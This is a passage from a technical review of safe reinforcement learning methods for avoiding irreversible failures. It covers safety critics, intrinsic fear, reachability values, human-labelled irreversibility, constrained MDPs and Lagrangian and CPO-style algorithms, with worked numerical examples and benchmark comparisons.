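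The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward and failed if it fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The comparison included four model-free methods with safety critics: Recovery RL; SQRL, which rejects risky actions; RCPO, which subtracts the estimated risk from the reward; and a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of a risk constraint during training. Over five runs per method, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns with far fewer failures. The same model-based algorithm without a penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often.

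The critics in this comparison could detect a fall only a few steps in advance. For the hopper, $\gamma_{risk}$ was 0.6 and the risk threshold was 0.3. The risk estimate for a fall that is otherwise certain is 0.36 two steps ahead, which exceeds the threshold, but 0.22 three steps ahead. With the settings for the other robots, the estimate exceeds the threshold only one to three steps in advance. Thomas and colleagues tuned these settings for each robot, but even the combination with the longest horizon would give only four steps' warning. Part of SMBPO's advantage may therefore come from its longer horizon rather than from its model.

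A higher $\gamma_{risk}$ would give earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, high risk estimates spread over so much of the state space that safe states became hard to distinguish from unsafe ones.

### Agents that forget catastrophes

An agent may learn to avoid a catastrophe and later forget to do so. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the Q-function. As the policy improves, catastrophes become a tiny share of the training data or drop out of the stored experience. The network's estimates for those states can then drift, and the agent returns to them. A large negative reward doesn't prevent this once the experience that contained it is gone.

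In the test game Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a slope between positions 0 and 1. Each move changes the position by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of similar size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest near the upper edge, but going over either end is a catastrophe. The DQN first learned to stay on the slope. With further training, it began always moving right, and the player fell again.

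The remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that keeps its own record of danger. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last $k_r$ states in a danger buffer, where $k_r$ is the *fear radius*. Earlier states, and those from episodes without a catastrophe, go into a safe buffer. The fear model $F$ learns to distinguish the two from equal numbers of examples, however rare catastrophes have become. Its output lowers the target for the Q-function:

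$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

The weight $\lambda$, called the *fear factor*, rises gradually from zero during training. In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

Although the researchers describe $F$ as a probability, sampling dangerous and safe states equally inflates it. Suppose 1 per cent of all recorded states are dangerous, and a given state precedes a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time. A perfectly trained fear model would score that state 0.5 instead of 0.01. With a penalty factor of 40, the agent would lose 20 points, in a game where it can earn at most 1 point per step.

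The fear radius also has to extend beyond the irrecoverable states. Lipton and colleagues first used a small radius for Cart-Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five steps before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct the pole. They then chose a radius of 20 so that the penalty covered states in which the agent could still recover.

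Lipton and colleagues justify penalising these viable states by assuming that good policies rarely enter the danger zone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time there, a perfect fear model lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. When the factor $\lambda$ is 40, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 2.5 per cent, because average reward cannot fall by more than 1 anyway.

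The researchers also tested agents on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN in all three, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents had learned to accept catastrophes in exchange for more points.

### Learning the safety margin

For systems too large for a grid, a neural network can use samples to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value, which is the smallest safety margin the system reaches under the best actions. *CrossSafe* (2026) calls the result an "HJ safety critic". It is meant to evaluate the best possible policy, whereas the critic in Recovery RL evaluates the current one.

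The exact recursion is unsuitable for learning because it can have several solutions. Suppose a parked car is 5 metres from a wall and can only stay where it is. Its value should be 5, but the recursion reduces to $V = \min\{5, V\}$, which holds for every number up to 5. If a network starts with an estimate of −1, the recursion will never correct it, and the network will keep classifying the parked car as beyond recovery.

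As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor. If negative margins mean failure, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_a V\big(T(x,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the current margin. Each update now shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so there is only one solution. For the parked car at $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate rises from −1 to above zero in 19 updates and eventually approaches 5. Chen and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

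The discounted value is never lower than the exact one, because it mixes in the current margin, which is at least as large as the minimum. It can therefore make an irrecoverable state look viable. In the earlier grid example, a car at speed 4 with a gap of 5 cells cannot avoid hitting the wall, and its exact value is −1. Braking leads to gaps of 2 and 0 and then to failure. The discounted values for this state are as follows:

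| Discount factor | Value | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.90 | irrecoverable |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | irrecoverable, by a narrow margin |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | viable, which is wrong |

A discount factor close to 1 reduces this error but slows learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also notes that some discounted versions change what the value means. It proposes an update rule that preserves the boundary, and its numerical results agree closely with the standard solution.

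Jiang and colleagues used the discounted equation to train a driving policy for slippery roads. Five professional drivers made more than 300 runs in a real car towards a stationary obstacle. The researchers mirrored and randomly shifted the data to obtain about 4.4 million transitions, with a collision in about 35 per cent of the trajectories. They then trained a network on these data to estimate a reachability value from the car's speed, rotation and position relative to the obstacle. In a second stage, they trained the policy in simulation, where the car incurred a cost whenever the learned value indicated that it had left the safe set.

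The recordings contain only the actions that the drivers took, so the network has to estimate the best action's margin from those examples. It uses a weighted average that gives better-than-average outcomes four times the weight of worse ones. Suppose half the examples from a state have a margin of 1 and the other half have −1. The estimate is 0.6, so the state correctly counts as safe. But if only one example in ten shows the successful manoeuvre, the estimate is about −0.38, and the network wrongly classifies the state as lost because the escape is rare in the recordings.

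In simulation, the trained policy avoided the obstacle and completed the manoeuvre with all ten random seeds. When the cost depended only on the current margin, the car still never collided but completed the manoeuvre in only 70 per cent of runs. In the other runs, it left the road, turned too far or failed to reach the target. Learned reachability improved recovery after the swerve, but the test does not show that it prevented collisions.

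Jiang and colleagues also tested the policy in a real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s with the policy and 1.24 m/s with a conventional planner and controller, and it avoided the obstacle both times. They report a single comparison and did not drive the real car with the policy trained without reachability, so this test doesn't isolate the benefit of the learned boundary.

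### Asking a person where it went wrong

Some outcomes are easier for a person to judge than for a designer to define with a formula. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that learns with few resets and may, for example, push an object off the table. They call a state irreversible if the robot can no longer get back to where it started, and they assume that an optimal policy never enters such a state. With their method, PAINT, the robot learns to avoid irreversible states and asks for a reset when it detects that it is in one.

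PAINT replaces the reward in every irreversible state with $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward. The robot cannot leave these states without help, so an action that leads to one has the value

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Any action that keeps the robot in reversible states is worth more than one that doesn't. The penalty is charged at the point of no return, so it doesn't have to grow with the time until damage occurs.

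To apply the penalty, PAINT has to identify irreversible states. Labelling each state separately would take too much work. However, once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until the next reset, so a person can label the whole sequence between two resets by finding the first irreversible state.

Suppose the robot visits seven states and makes the irreversible mistake on entering the sixth. PAINT first requests a label for state 4, which is reversible, so states 1 to 3 must be reversible too. It then requests a label for state 6, which is irreversible, so state 7 must be irreversible too. The third label shows that state 5 is reversible, which completes the classification of all seven states.

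For a sequence of $T$ states, there are $T+1$ possibilities, since the first irreversible state may be any of them or none. Each answer roughly halves the number of possibilities, so the search needs at most

$$\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$$

labels. For 25,000 states, this is 15. Doubling the length of the sequence adds only one more question.

The results from the four simulated tasks are consistent with this calculation.

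| Task | Resets | Labels | Labels per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal in a maze with trenches | about 400 | 3,260 | 8 |
| Moving a mug on a table | 80 | 1,021 | 13 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 | 17 |
| Running at a target speed without flipping over | about 750 | 8,748 | 12 |

In the maze, SMBPO and SQRL used a label for each of the 200,000 steps. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT also needed far fewer resets than earlier methods for learning with little supervision.

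PAINT trains a classifier on the labels and requests a reset when it classifies the current state as irreversible, so the request comes only after the mistake. In the maze, the agent also took random actions to collect more examples after the classifier predicted that it was stuck. This improved learning, but random actions would be a poor strategy for a car that can no longer avoid a collision.

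The classifier may also misclassify states that are rare in its training data. In the maze, it labeled every region off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could leave. This did no harm because the agent had no reason to go there. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, which would delay the agent's request for help.

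Xie and colleagues prove that the learned policy approaches the optimal one as the classifier's largest error, $\delta$, approaches zero. Its value falls short by at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100 points. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the bound is therefore informative only when $\delta$ is below 0.005. Even at $\delta = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 200 points.

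Binary search would also work for irrecoverable states in a deterministic system, because the agent cannot return from one to a viable state without failing, but the labels would be harder to provide. A person can see that a mug is on the floor but may not know when a car became unable to stop in time. Irreversibility labels do not solve this problem, since an irreversible state can be safe.

### Learning what can be undone

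An agent can also estimate reversibility without human labels. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a measure called *precedence*, which is how often one state comes after another in the agent's experience. If a broken vase always comes after an intact one, the score is 1, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If an open door comes after a closed one about as often as before it, the score is about 0.5, which suggests that the agent can undo the change.

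The score depends on what the agent happens to do. If a robot always drives through a gate in the same direction, the score will be 1 even if the robot could easily turn round. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) raises this objection and proposes directly estimating the probability $\Phi(s,a)$ that an agent will be back in state $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$ there. The method subtracts $\lambda(1-\Phi)$ from the reward. This estimate also depends on the agent's policy, because it counts only the returns to $s$ that the agent actually makes.

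The method can also undo an action. If the new estimate of an action's value falls below a threshold based on the old one, the algorithm lowers the old estimate and returns the agent to its previous state. Sorstkins and colleagues call this a rollback. They tested it for 100,000 episodes on each of two small grid tasks.

| Task and method | Average return | Failures per episode | Rollbacks per episode |
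|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | none |
| Cliff, reversibility penalty alone | −427.5 | 2.38 | none |
| Cliff, rollback alone | −174.9 | 0.004 | 2.4 |
| Cliff, full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | 3.4 |
| Taxi, ordinary Q-learning | −1,652.9 | 110.2 | none |
| Taxi, reversibility penalty alone | −1,686.1 | 111.8 | none |
| Taxi, rollback alone | −551.8 | 0.03 | 110.3 |
| Taxi, full method | −567.1 | 0.07 | 111.5 |

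In the cliff task, the agent fails when it falls, which loses 100 points and returns it to the start. In the taxi task, it fails when it tries to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. The reversibility penalty alone slightly worsened results on both tasks. One likely reason is that an agent heading straight for its goal never returns to earlier states, so the penalty discourages useful progress as well as dangerous moves.

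The rollbacks account for all the improvement, but the agent may not have learned to avoid failures. With the full method, the taxi agent needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal moves under ordinary Q-learning. It probably attempted about as many illegal moves as the ordinary agent, and the simulator undid them. The reported returns are also consistent only if an undone step is not penalized. So in the cliff task, if the simulator reverses a step over the edge, the agent doesn't lose 100 points and the fall isn't counted. A real robot cannot use this method after a collision, because nothing can put it back in its previous state.

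### Which methods have to see a failure

A method can learn without real failures if it can identify failures among the states it predicts. SMBPO can do this because the designer supplies a function that classifies any state as a failure or not. A reachability method can also do it if the designer knows the margin $\ell(x)$, such as the distance to an obstacle, which shrinks before contact. A method whose only signal is a record of past accidents can't learn until some accidents have happened.

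| Method | Does it need real failures? |
|---|---|
| Recovery RL | yes, though people can arrange them before training |
| SMBPO | not in principle, but its predictions must be accurate near failure |
| Intrinsic fear | yes, because the danger buffer is empty until the first one |
| Learned reachability | no, if the designer knows the margin and the data cover the dynamics near the boundary |
| PAINT | it needs to enter irreversible states, whether or not they are harmful |
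| Precedence | no, but it has to observe the irreversible changes |
| Rollback | it takes the bad step before undoing it |

SMBPO can avoid real failures in principle, but its robots still fell during training because their models were inaccurate at first. Ganai and colleagues point out that learning reachability takes many samples, which is a problem when the agent has few attempts. The agent can also forget what it has learned.

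Designers can sometimes collect the necessary data where failures do little harm. A robot can topple foam blocks under supervision before it handles glass. For a car, designers can shift the recorded position of an obstacle to turn a near miss into a collision in the data, without a real crash. The shifted data show what the car would have done with the obstacle in its path, but not how its tyres would have behaved in a harder swerve that no driver attempted.

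## How do constrained decision processes treat a failure that cannot be undone?

An agent that can estimate its risk of failure still needs a rule for how much risk to accept. A failure penalty sets this indirectly, as a price, while a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets it directly, as a limit on the expected total of a separate cost $c \ge 0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

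The cost has its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma_c = 1$, then $J_c$ is the probability of ever failing (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020, *Assured RL*).

A smaller $\gamma_c$ weakens the limit on discounted cost. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that discounting makes later violations count for less. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a crash with a cost of 1 that happens 459 steps away has a discounted cost just below 0.01. A policy that crashes at that step on every run therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

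### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the algorithm find its size:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The agent improves its policy for the current weight $\lambda$. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is below the limit.

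Suppose a car chooses its speed $v$ for a trip, up to 30 m/s. It earns $10v$ points and crashes with probability $v^2/10{,}000$, and crashes are allowed on at most 1 per cent of trips. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a crash, so the best speed is $50{,}000/\lambda$ or 30 m/s, whichever is lower. After each round, it increases $\lambda$ by 50,000 times the amount by which the crash probability exceeds 0.01.

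| Round | Weight $\lambda$ | Speed | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 m/s | 9% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 12.5 m/s | 1.56% |
| 3 | 4,281 | 11.7 m/s | 1.36% |
| 4 | 4,463 | 11.2 m/s | 1.26% |
| 5 | 4,591 | 10.9 m/s | 1.19% |

The weight $\lambda$ approaches 5,000, at which the car drives at 10 m/s and just meets the crash limit. The designer never had to work out that the penalty for a crash should be 5,000 points. But every round in the table breaks the limit. With 100 trips per round, about 14 crashes are expected in five rounds, while the limit allows 5. If the algorithm adjusted the weight twice as fast, $\lambda$ would jump to 8,000 in the second round and the car would slow to 6.25 m/s, well below the 10 m/s that the limit allows.

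*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) makes the same objection in general terms. A Lagrangian policy becomes safe only in the long run, with little assurance about the policies used during training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a further problem when the cost limit is zero. Because the cost can never fall below zero, the penalty weight $\lambda$ can only rise. If $\lambda$ starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely until it has risen enough, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay overcautious.

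### Staying within the limit at every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to satisfy the limit at each update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the ideal version looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta,$$

where $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The second condition defines a *trust region*, within which data from the current policy still give reasonable estimates for the new one. If no policy in the region satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as far as possible and ignores the reward.

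Wagner and colleagues show that recovery steps can leave the agent stuck when the limit is zero. In their example, the agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is harmless and another is costly. The best policy always enters and then takes the harmless action. But while the agent sometimes takes the costly action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. An agent that initially enters one time in ten can never earn more than a tenth of the best return.

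SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75 per cent in the experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. The update can use the rest of the permitted change to increase reward. With finitely many states and actions, the ideal version's cost converges to the lowest achievable, and its reward to the highest possible at that cost. At a share of 100 per cent, the update is the same as CPO's.

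### Averaging disasters against safe runs

A limit on expected cost suits damage that accumulates, such as wear on a gearbox. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. They argue that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable, so a positive limit does not express what the designer wants.

In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the usual limit on average cost is 25 per episode. A robot meets this limit if it has a cost of 25 in every episode, or a cost of zero in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. The limit is even less suitable for a failure that ends the episode. If the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the episode, the total never exceeds 1, so a limit of 25 allows a crash in every episode.

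Averages can also hide danger within a single run. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that a car must keep a safe distance at every moment, since a collision takes only one time step. Suppose the minimum gap is 10 metres. A car that stays 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead for 59 seconds and closes to 5 metres for one second has an average gap of about 49 metres.

A similar problem affects how some theoretical work measures safety during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) notes that earlier papers add up the difference between cost and limit over all episodes, so an agent that exceeds the limit by 5 in one episode and stays 5 below it in the next has a total violation of zero.

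### When no penalty gives the right policy

If the designer accepts some risk, the Lagrangian method seems able to find the matching penalty. *Safe Value Functions* gives a small example in which even the correct penalty is not enough.

An agent is in a viable state and can stay there, earning nothing, or leave. Leaving earns 1 point, but one step later the agent is in the failure set. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a failure one step away counts as a risk of 0.1. The designer limits the discounted risk to 0.01. If the agent leaves with probability $\theta$, its risk is $0.1\theta$, so the best permitted policy has $\theta = 0.1$. (This treats leaving as a single decision. If the agent decides afresh at every step, the highest permitted value is 1/11.)

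Now suppose a penalty $p$ for failure replaces the limit. The expected return is

$$\theta\,(1 - 0.1p).$$

If $p$ is below 10, the best policy always leaves and always fails. If $p$ is above 10, the best policy never leaves, which is safe but gives up reward that the limit would allow. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every $\theta$, so the policy the designer wants and the one that fails every time are both optimal, and a learning algorithm can't use the return to choose between them.

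This is consistent with *strong duality* for CMDPs, which guarantees a penalty at which at least one policy is optimal for both problems, but not that every optimal policy of the penalised problem meets the limit. The difficulty arises because the best policy under a positive risk limit is generally random. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that isn't random, and random choices can be optimal only between actions of equal value. The right penalty therefore has to make the safe and unsafe actions equally good.

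The Lagrangian method would not settle here. The agent always leaves when the weight $\lambda$ is below 10, which puts its risk 0.09 above the limit, and always stays when $\lambda$ is above 10, which puts its risk 0.01 below the limit. The weight therefore rises nine times as fast as it falls, and the agent leaves in about one round in ten. The risk averaged over training meets the limit of 0.01, but each policy either exceeds the limit or takes none of the permitted risk, and training may stop at one that exceeds it. This problem does not arise in the earlier car example because each extra metre per second adds more risk than the last, so every weight has a single best speed.

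### A limit of zero

The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. Since costs cannot be negative, their expected total is zero only if the probability of failure is zero. *Safe Value Functions* shows that the agent then faces an ordinary decision problem, restricted to the states in the viability kernel and the actions that keep it there. This problem has no separate constraint, so it has an optimal policy that isn't random. This is also why a large enough penalty works in this case. In the two-state example, any penalty above 10 makes the agent stay.

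When the limit is zero, the best policy also doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs, though it can under a positive limit. Suppose a car has a 2 per cent risk of crashing when it starts on ice and none when it starts on a dry road. If half its trips start on ice, its overall risk is 1 per cent, which meets a limit of 1 per cent. If 60 per cent start on ice, the overall risk is 1.2 per cent, and the car needs a different policy.

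The proof in *Safe Value Functions* covers only deterministic systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* extends the result to random outcomes by counting an action as safe only if every possible next state is in the kernel. A perfect safety filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces all others. The agent learns with an ordinary algorithm, as if the filter were part of its environment. The paper proves that the agent never leaves the kernel, even during training, and that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible with the filter is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any safe policy. The theorem requires every episode to start in the kernel and the dynamics to stay the same over time. Above all, it requires a perfect filter, which means knowing exactly which actions keep the agent viable.

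### Ruling out actions by experience

Castellano and colleagues let the agent discover these actions itself. After each transition, the agent receives a reward and a damage signal $D$, which is 1 for a forbidden transition and 0 for any other. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, all starting at zero. After each transition, the algorithm adds $\log(1-D)$ and the next state's highest entry to the entry for the action just taken. The logarithm is zero if there was no damage and minus infinity if there was. An entry of minus infinity can never rise again, and the agent never repeats that action in that state. When a state has no actions left, the algorithm ends any episode that reaches it and records damage for the action that led there, so entries of minus infinity spread backwards from the failure one state at a time.

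In the earlier grid example, a car at speed 2 with no gap crashes whatever it does. It must crash there three times, once for each action, before the state has no actions left. From then on, if the car brakes at speed 3 with a gap of 2, it reaches that state and the episode ends before the crash. On a real road, ending the episode would not stop the car. If the state is irrecoverable, ending early prevents a crash only in a simulator, or if someone can intervene in a way that the agent cannot.

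The method needs no model of the dynamics, but it requires finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that the agent never repeats an action it has identified as unsafe, though it doesn't prevent the first failure. It is also as strict as the worst-case definition of irrecoverability, since one accident in a million tries rules out an action forever.

Castellano and colleagues tested the new method in a small maze where hitting a wall counts as damage, with 1,000 training runs per method. Ordinary Q-learning, with an infinite penalty for hitting walls, learned about as quickly but kept hitting them because a tenth of its actions were random exploration. With the new method, the number of collisions levelled off. Some agents settled on a longer route that avoided a narrow corridor where two of the four actions lead into a wall.

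Xiong and colleagues compute the unsafe region backwards instead. Each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and it is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For an episode of $H$ steps, they start with the set $\mathcal{U}_H$ of unsafe states and work back:

$$\mathcal{U}_h = \mathcal{U}_{h+1} \cup \{s : \text{every action may lead from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{U}_{h+1}\}.$$

A state in $\mathcal{U}_h$ has no action that is sure to avoid danger before the episode ends. The sets depend on the time left. In the grid example, a car at speed 4 with a gap of 5 can delay its crash until the third step, so it counts as safe if the episode has only two steps left.

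The agent learns the costs and possible transitions from experience. It starts by assuming that all actions are safe and enlarges the sets as it observes more. The only requirement is that the starting state is not in $\mathcal{U}_1$. If the agent's estimates place it in one of these sets, it ignores safety and maximises reward, so it has no incentive to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The guarantee limits the *step-wise violation*, which adds up $\max(c(s)-\tau, 0)$ over all steps, so safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, it grows no faster than

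$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The average violation per step therefore falls towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by some minimum amount, the total eventually stops growing. Zero violation from the outset is impossible, because the agent initially knows nothing about its surroundings. The second term can also be enormous. For 100 states, 5 actions and 50-step episodes, it is 125 million. No step can add more than 1 to the violation, so the bound says nothing about the first 125 million steps.

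### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

For damage that accumulates, the agent can keep track of how much more it may incur. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, treat the limit as a budget for each run and add the remaining amount $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

While the remaining budget $z$ is at least zero, the agent earns its usual reward. Once $z$ falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed negative reward $-n$ at every step instead. A robot whose motor may overheat for at most five seconds per shift can take more care as the five seconds run out, but only if its policy receives $z$ as well as the motor's temperature. Designers can add the budget to an existing environment and train with any standard algorithm, and a single policy can learn to handle many budgets.

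The method needs only the cost signal and the budget. With an infinite $n$, an optimal policy stays within the budget on every run, not just on average, if some policy can. In practice $n$ is finite, so it is again a failure penalty, and the agent may exceed the budget if the reward is high enough. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as $n$ grows.

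The budget is less useful for a failure that happens only once. Before a crash, the car has incurred no cost, so the remaining budget does not reflect the danger ahead. Discounting can even bring a crash within the budget. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an unspent budget of 0.01 grows to 1 after 459 steps, which is enough to allow a crash with a cost of 1. A budget of exactly zero avoids this.

In later work on learning from recorded data, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) identifies the pairs of state and remaining budget from which the agent can always stay within the budget. This extends the viability kernel to costs that accumulate. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), McMahan and Zhu proved that problems can be computationally hard when their limits must hold at every step with probability 1.

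### Building on a safe policy

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already satisfies the limit. They give each state $x$ an allowance $L(x)$ for expected future cost, known as a Lyapunov function. At the starting state, it must not exceed the limit $d$. A new policy $\pi$ is permitted if, in every state,

$$c(x) + \sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x' \mid x,a)\,L(x') \;\le\; L(x).$$

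The current cost plus the expected allowance at the next step must not exceed the current allowance. Any policy that meets this condition at every step also meets the overall limit.

Suppose a car is allowed a 1 per cent risk of crashing on a ten-step trip, and its baseline policy has a risk of 0.4 per cent, spread evenly over the steps. If the remaining 0.6 points are also spread evenly, the allowance for the rest of the trip starts at 1 per cent and falls by 0.1 points per step. Halfway through, it is 0.5 per cent and will be 0.4 per cent at the next step, so the car may accept a 0.1 per cent risk on the current step. An irrecoverable state needs an allowance of at least 100 per cent, because no policy can avoid a crash from there. The car's chance of entering such a state on this step can therefore be at most about 0.1 per cent.

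Each new policy can serve as the next baseline, and every policy in the sequence meets the limit. The result is also optimal if the baseline is close enough to the best policy. These guarantees assume exact values, which the algorithm has to estimate in unknown environments.

A Lyapunov function makes the limit hold throughout training, but the limit still applies to an average. With a limit of zero, the agent can only visit states from which the baseline policy never fails. If the baseline can brake but not swerve, the new policy can't enter a state where only a swerve would avoid a crash.

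### Limiting the worst moment

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the total cost with the worst violation in a run. Let $h(s)$ measure the violation in state $s$, with positive values in the failure set. The constraint is

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t}\, h(s_t) \le 0$$

for every starting state $s$ in the viability kernel. For starting states outside the kernel, no policy can satisfy it, so the objective changes to making the worst violation as small as possible. If $h$ increases with the speed of impact, the agent therefore has a reason to brake even when it can't avoid the crash.

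The algorithm is not given the kernel in advance. It assigns each state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$, which a neural network estimates. In an irrecoverable state, the constraint stays violated whatever the policy does, so the multiplier rises to a cap. Ganai and colleagues point out that the reward then hardly matters in that state, so the agent mainly learns to reduce the violation.

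The designer must supply $h$ but not the dynamics. The paper assumes deterministic dynamics and proves convergence to a local optimum. If the starting states include the whole viability kernel, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe when started from any viable state.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes three criticisms of the approach. An agent that has left the safe region may not return even when it could, such as a car that stays on the wrong side of an empty road. The maximum is also a weak learning signal, because it doesn't change when the agent reduces a smaller violation elsewhere in the run. Finally, a strict division into safe and lost states becomes too conservative when outcomes are random.

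### Results on benchmark tasks

OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym made CMDP algorithms easier to compare. Its simulated robots move towards goals or push objects around hazards, and each violation adds to a cost. Unconstrained agents earned high rewards but broke the limits. According to *Physical AI*, Lagrangian methods stayed within the limits more consistently than CPO. *Safe Value Functions* cites this result as a sign that penalties work better in practice than their reputation suggests.

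Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, is designed around expected total cost rather than survival, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Many of its violations are also recoverable. For example, a robot that enters a hazard zone can drive out and continue. A good score is therefore weak evidence about how an agent handles failures that cannot be undone.

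Wagner and colleagues made the test stricter by setting the limit to zero and measuring the share of episodes without any violation. The table shows two of their seven tasks, in which a robot must reach goals among hazards. "Safe reward" is the average return, with any episode with a violation counted as zero.

| Method | Point robot: episodes without violation | Safe reward | Car robot: episodes without violation | Safe reward |
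|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 82% | −0.73 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |

PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms for improving a policy. Under a zero limit, CPO was safer than both Lagrangian methods, but its negative rewards show that it made no progress on the task. SB-TRPO earned the most reward but broke the constraint in about a third of episodes. Raising the limit for the older methods to 15 made them much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their rewards. All these figures describe policies at the end of training.

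*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) also measured violations during training. The benchmark runs up to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. Each method was trained for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows how often each method's final policy met the limit, and in how many of the 24 settings it had the highest reward among the policies that met it.

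| Method | Met the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID, a steadier Lagrangian method | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 |
| P3O, with a gradually rising penalty | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS, related to CPO | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |

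Agents met the limit nearly twice as often when the penalty was adjusted during training as when it was fixed, though a different fixed weight might have done better. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but seldom earned the highest reward.

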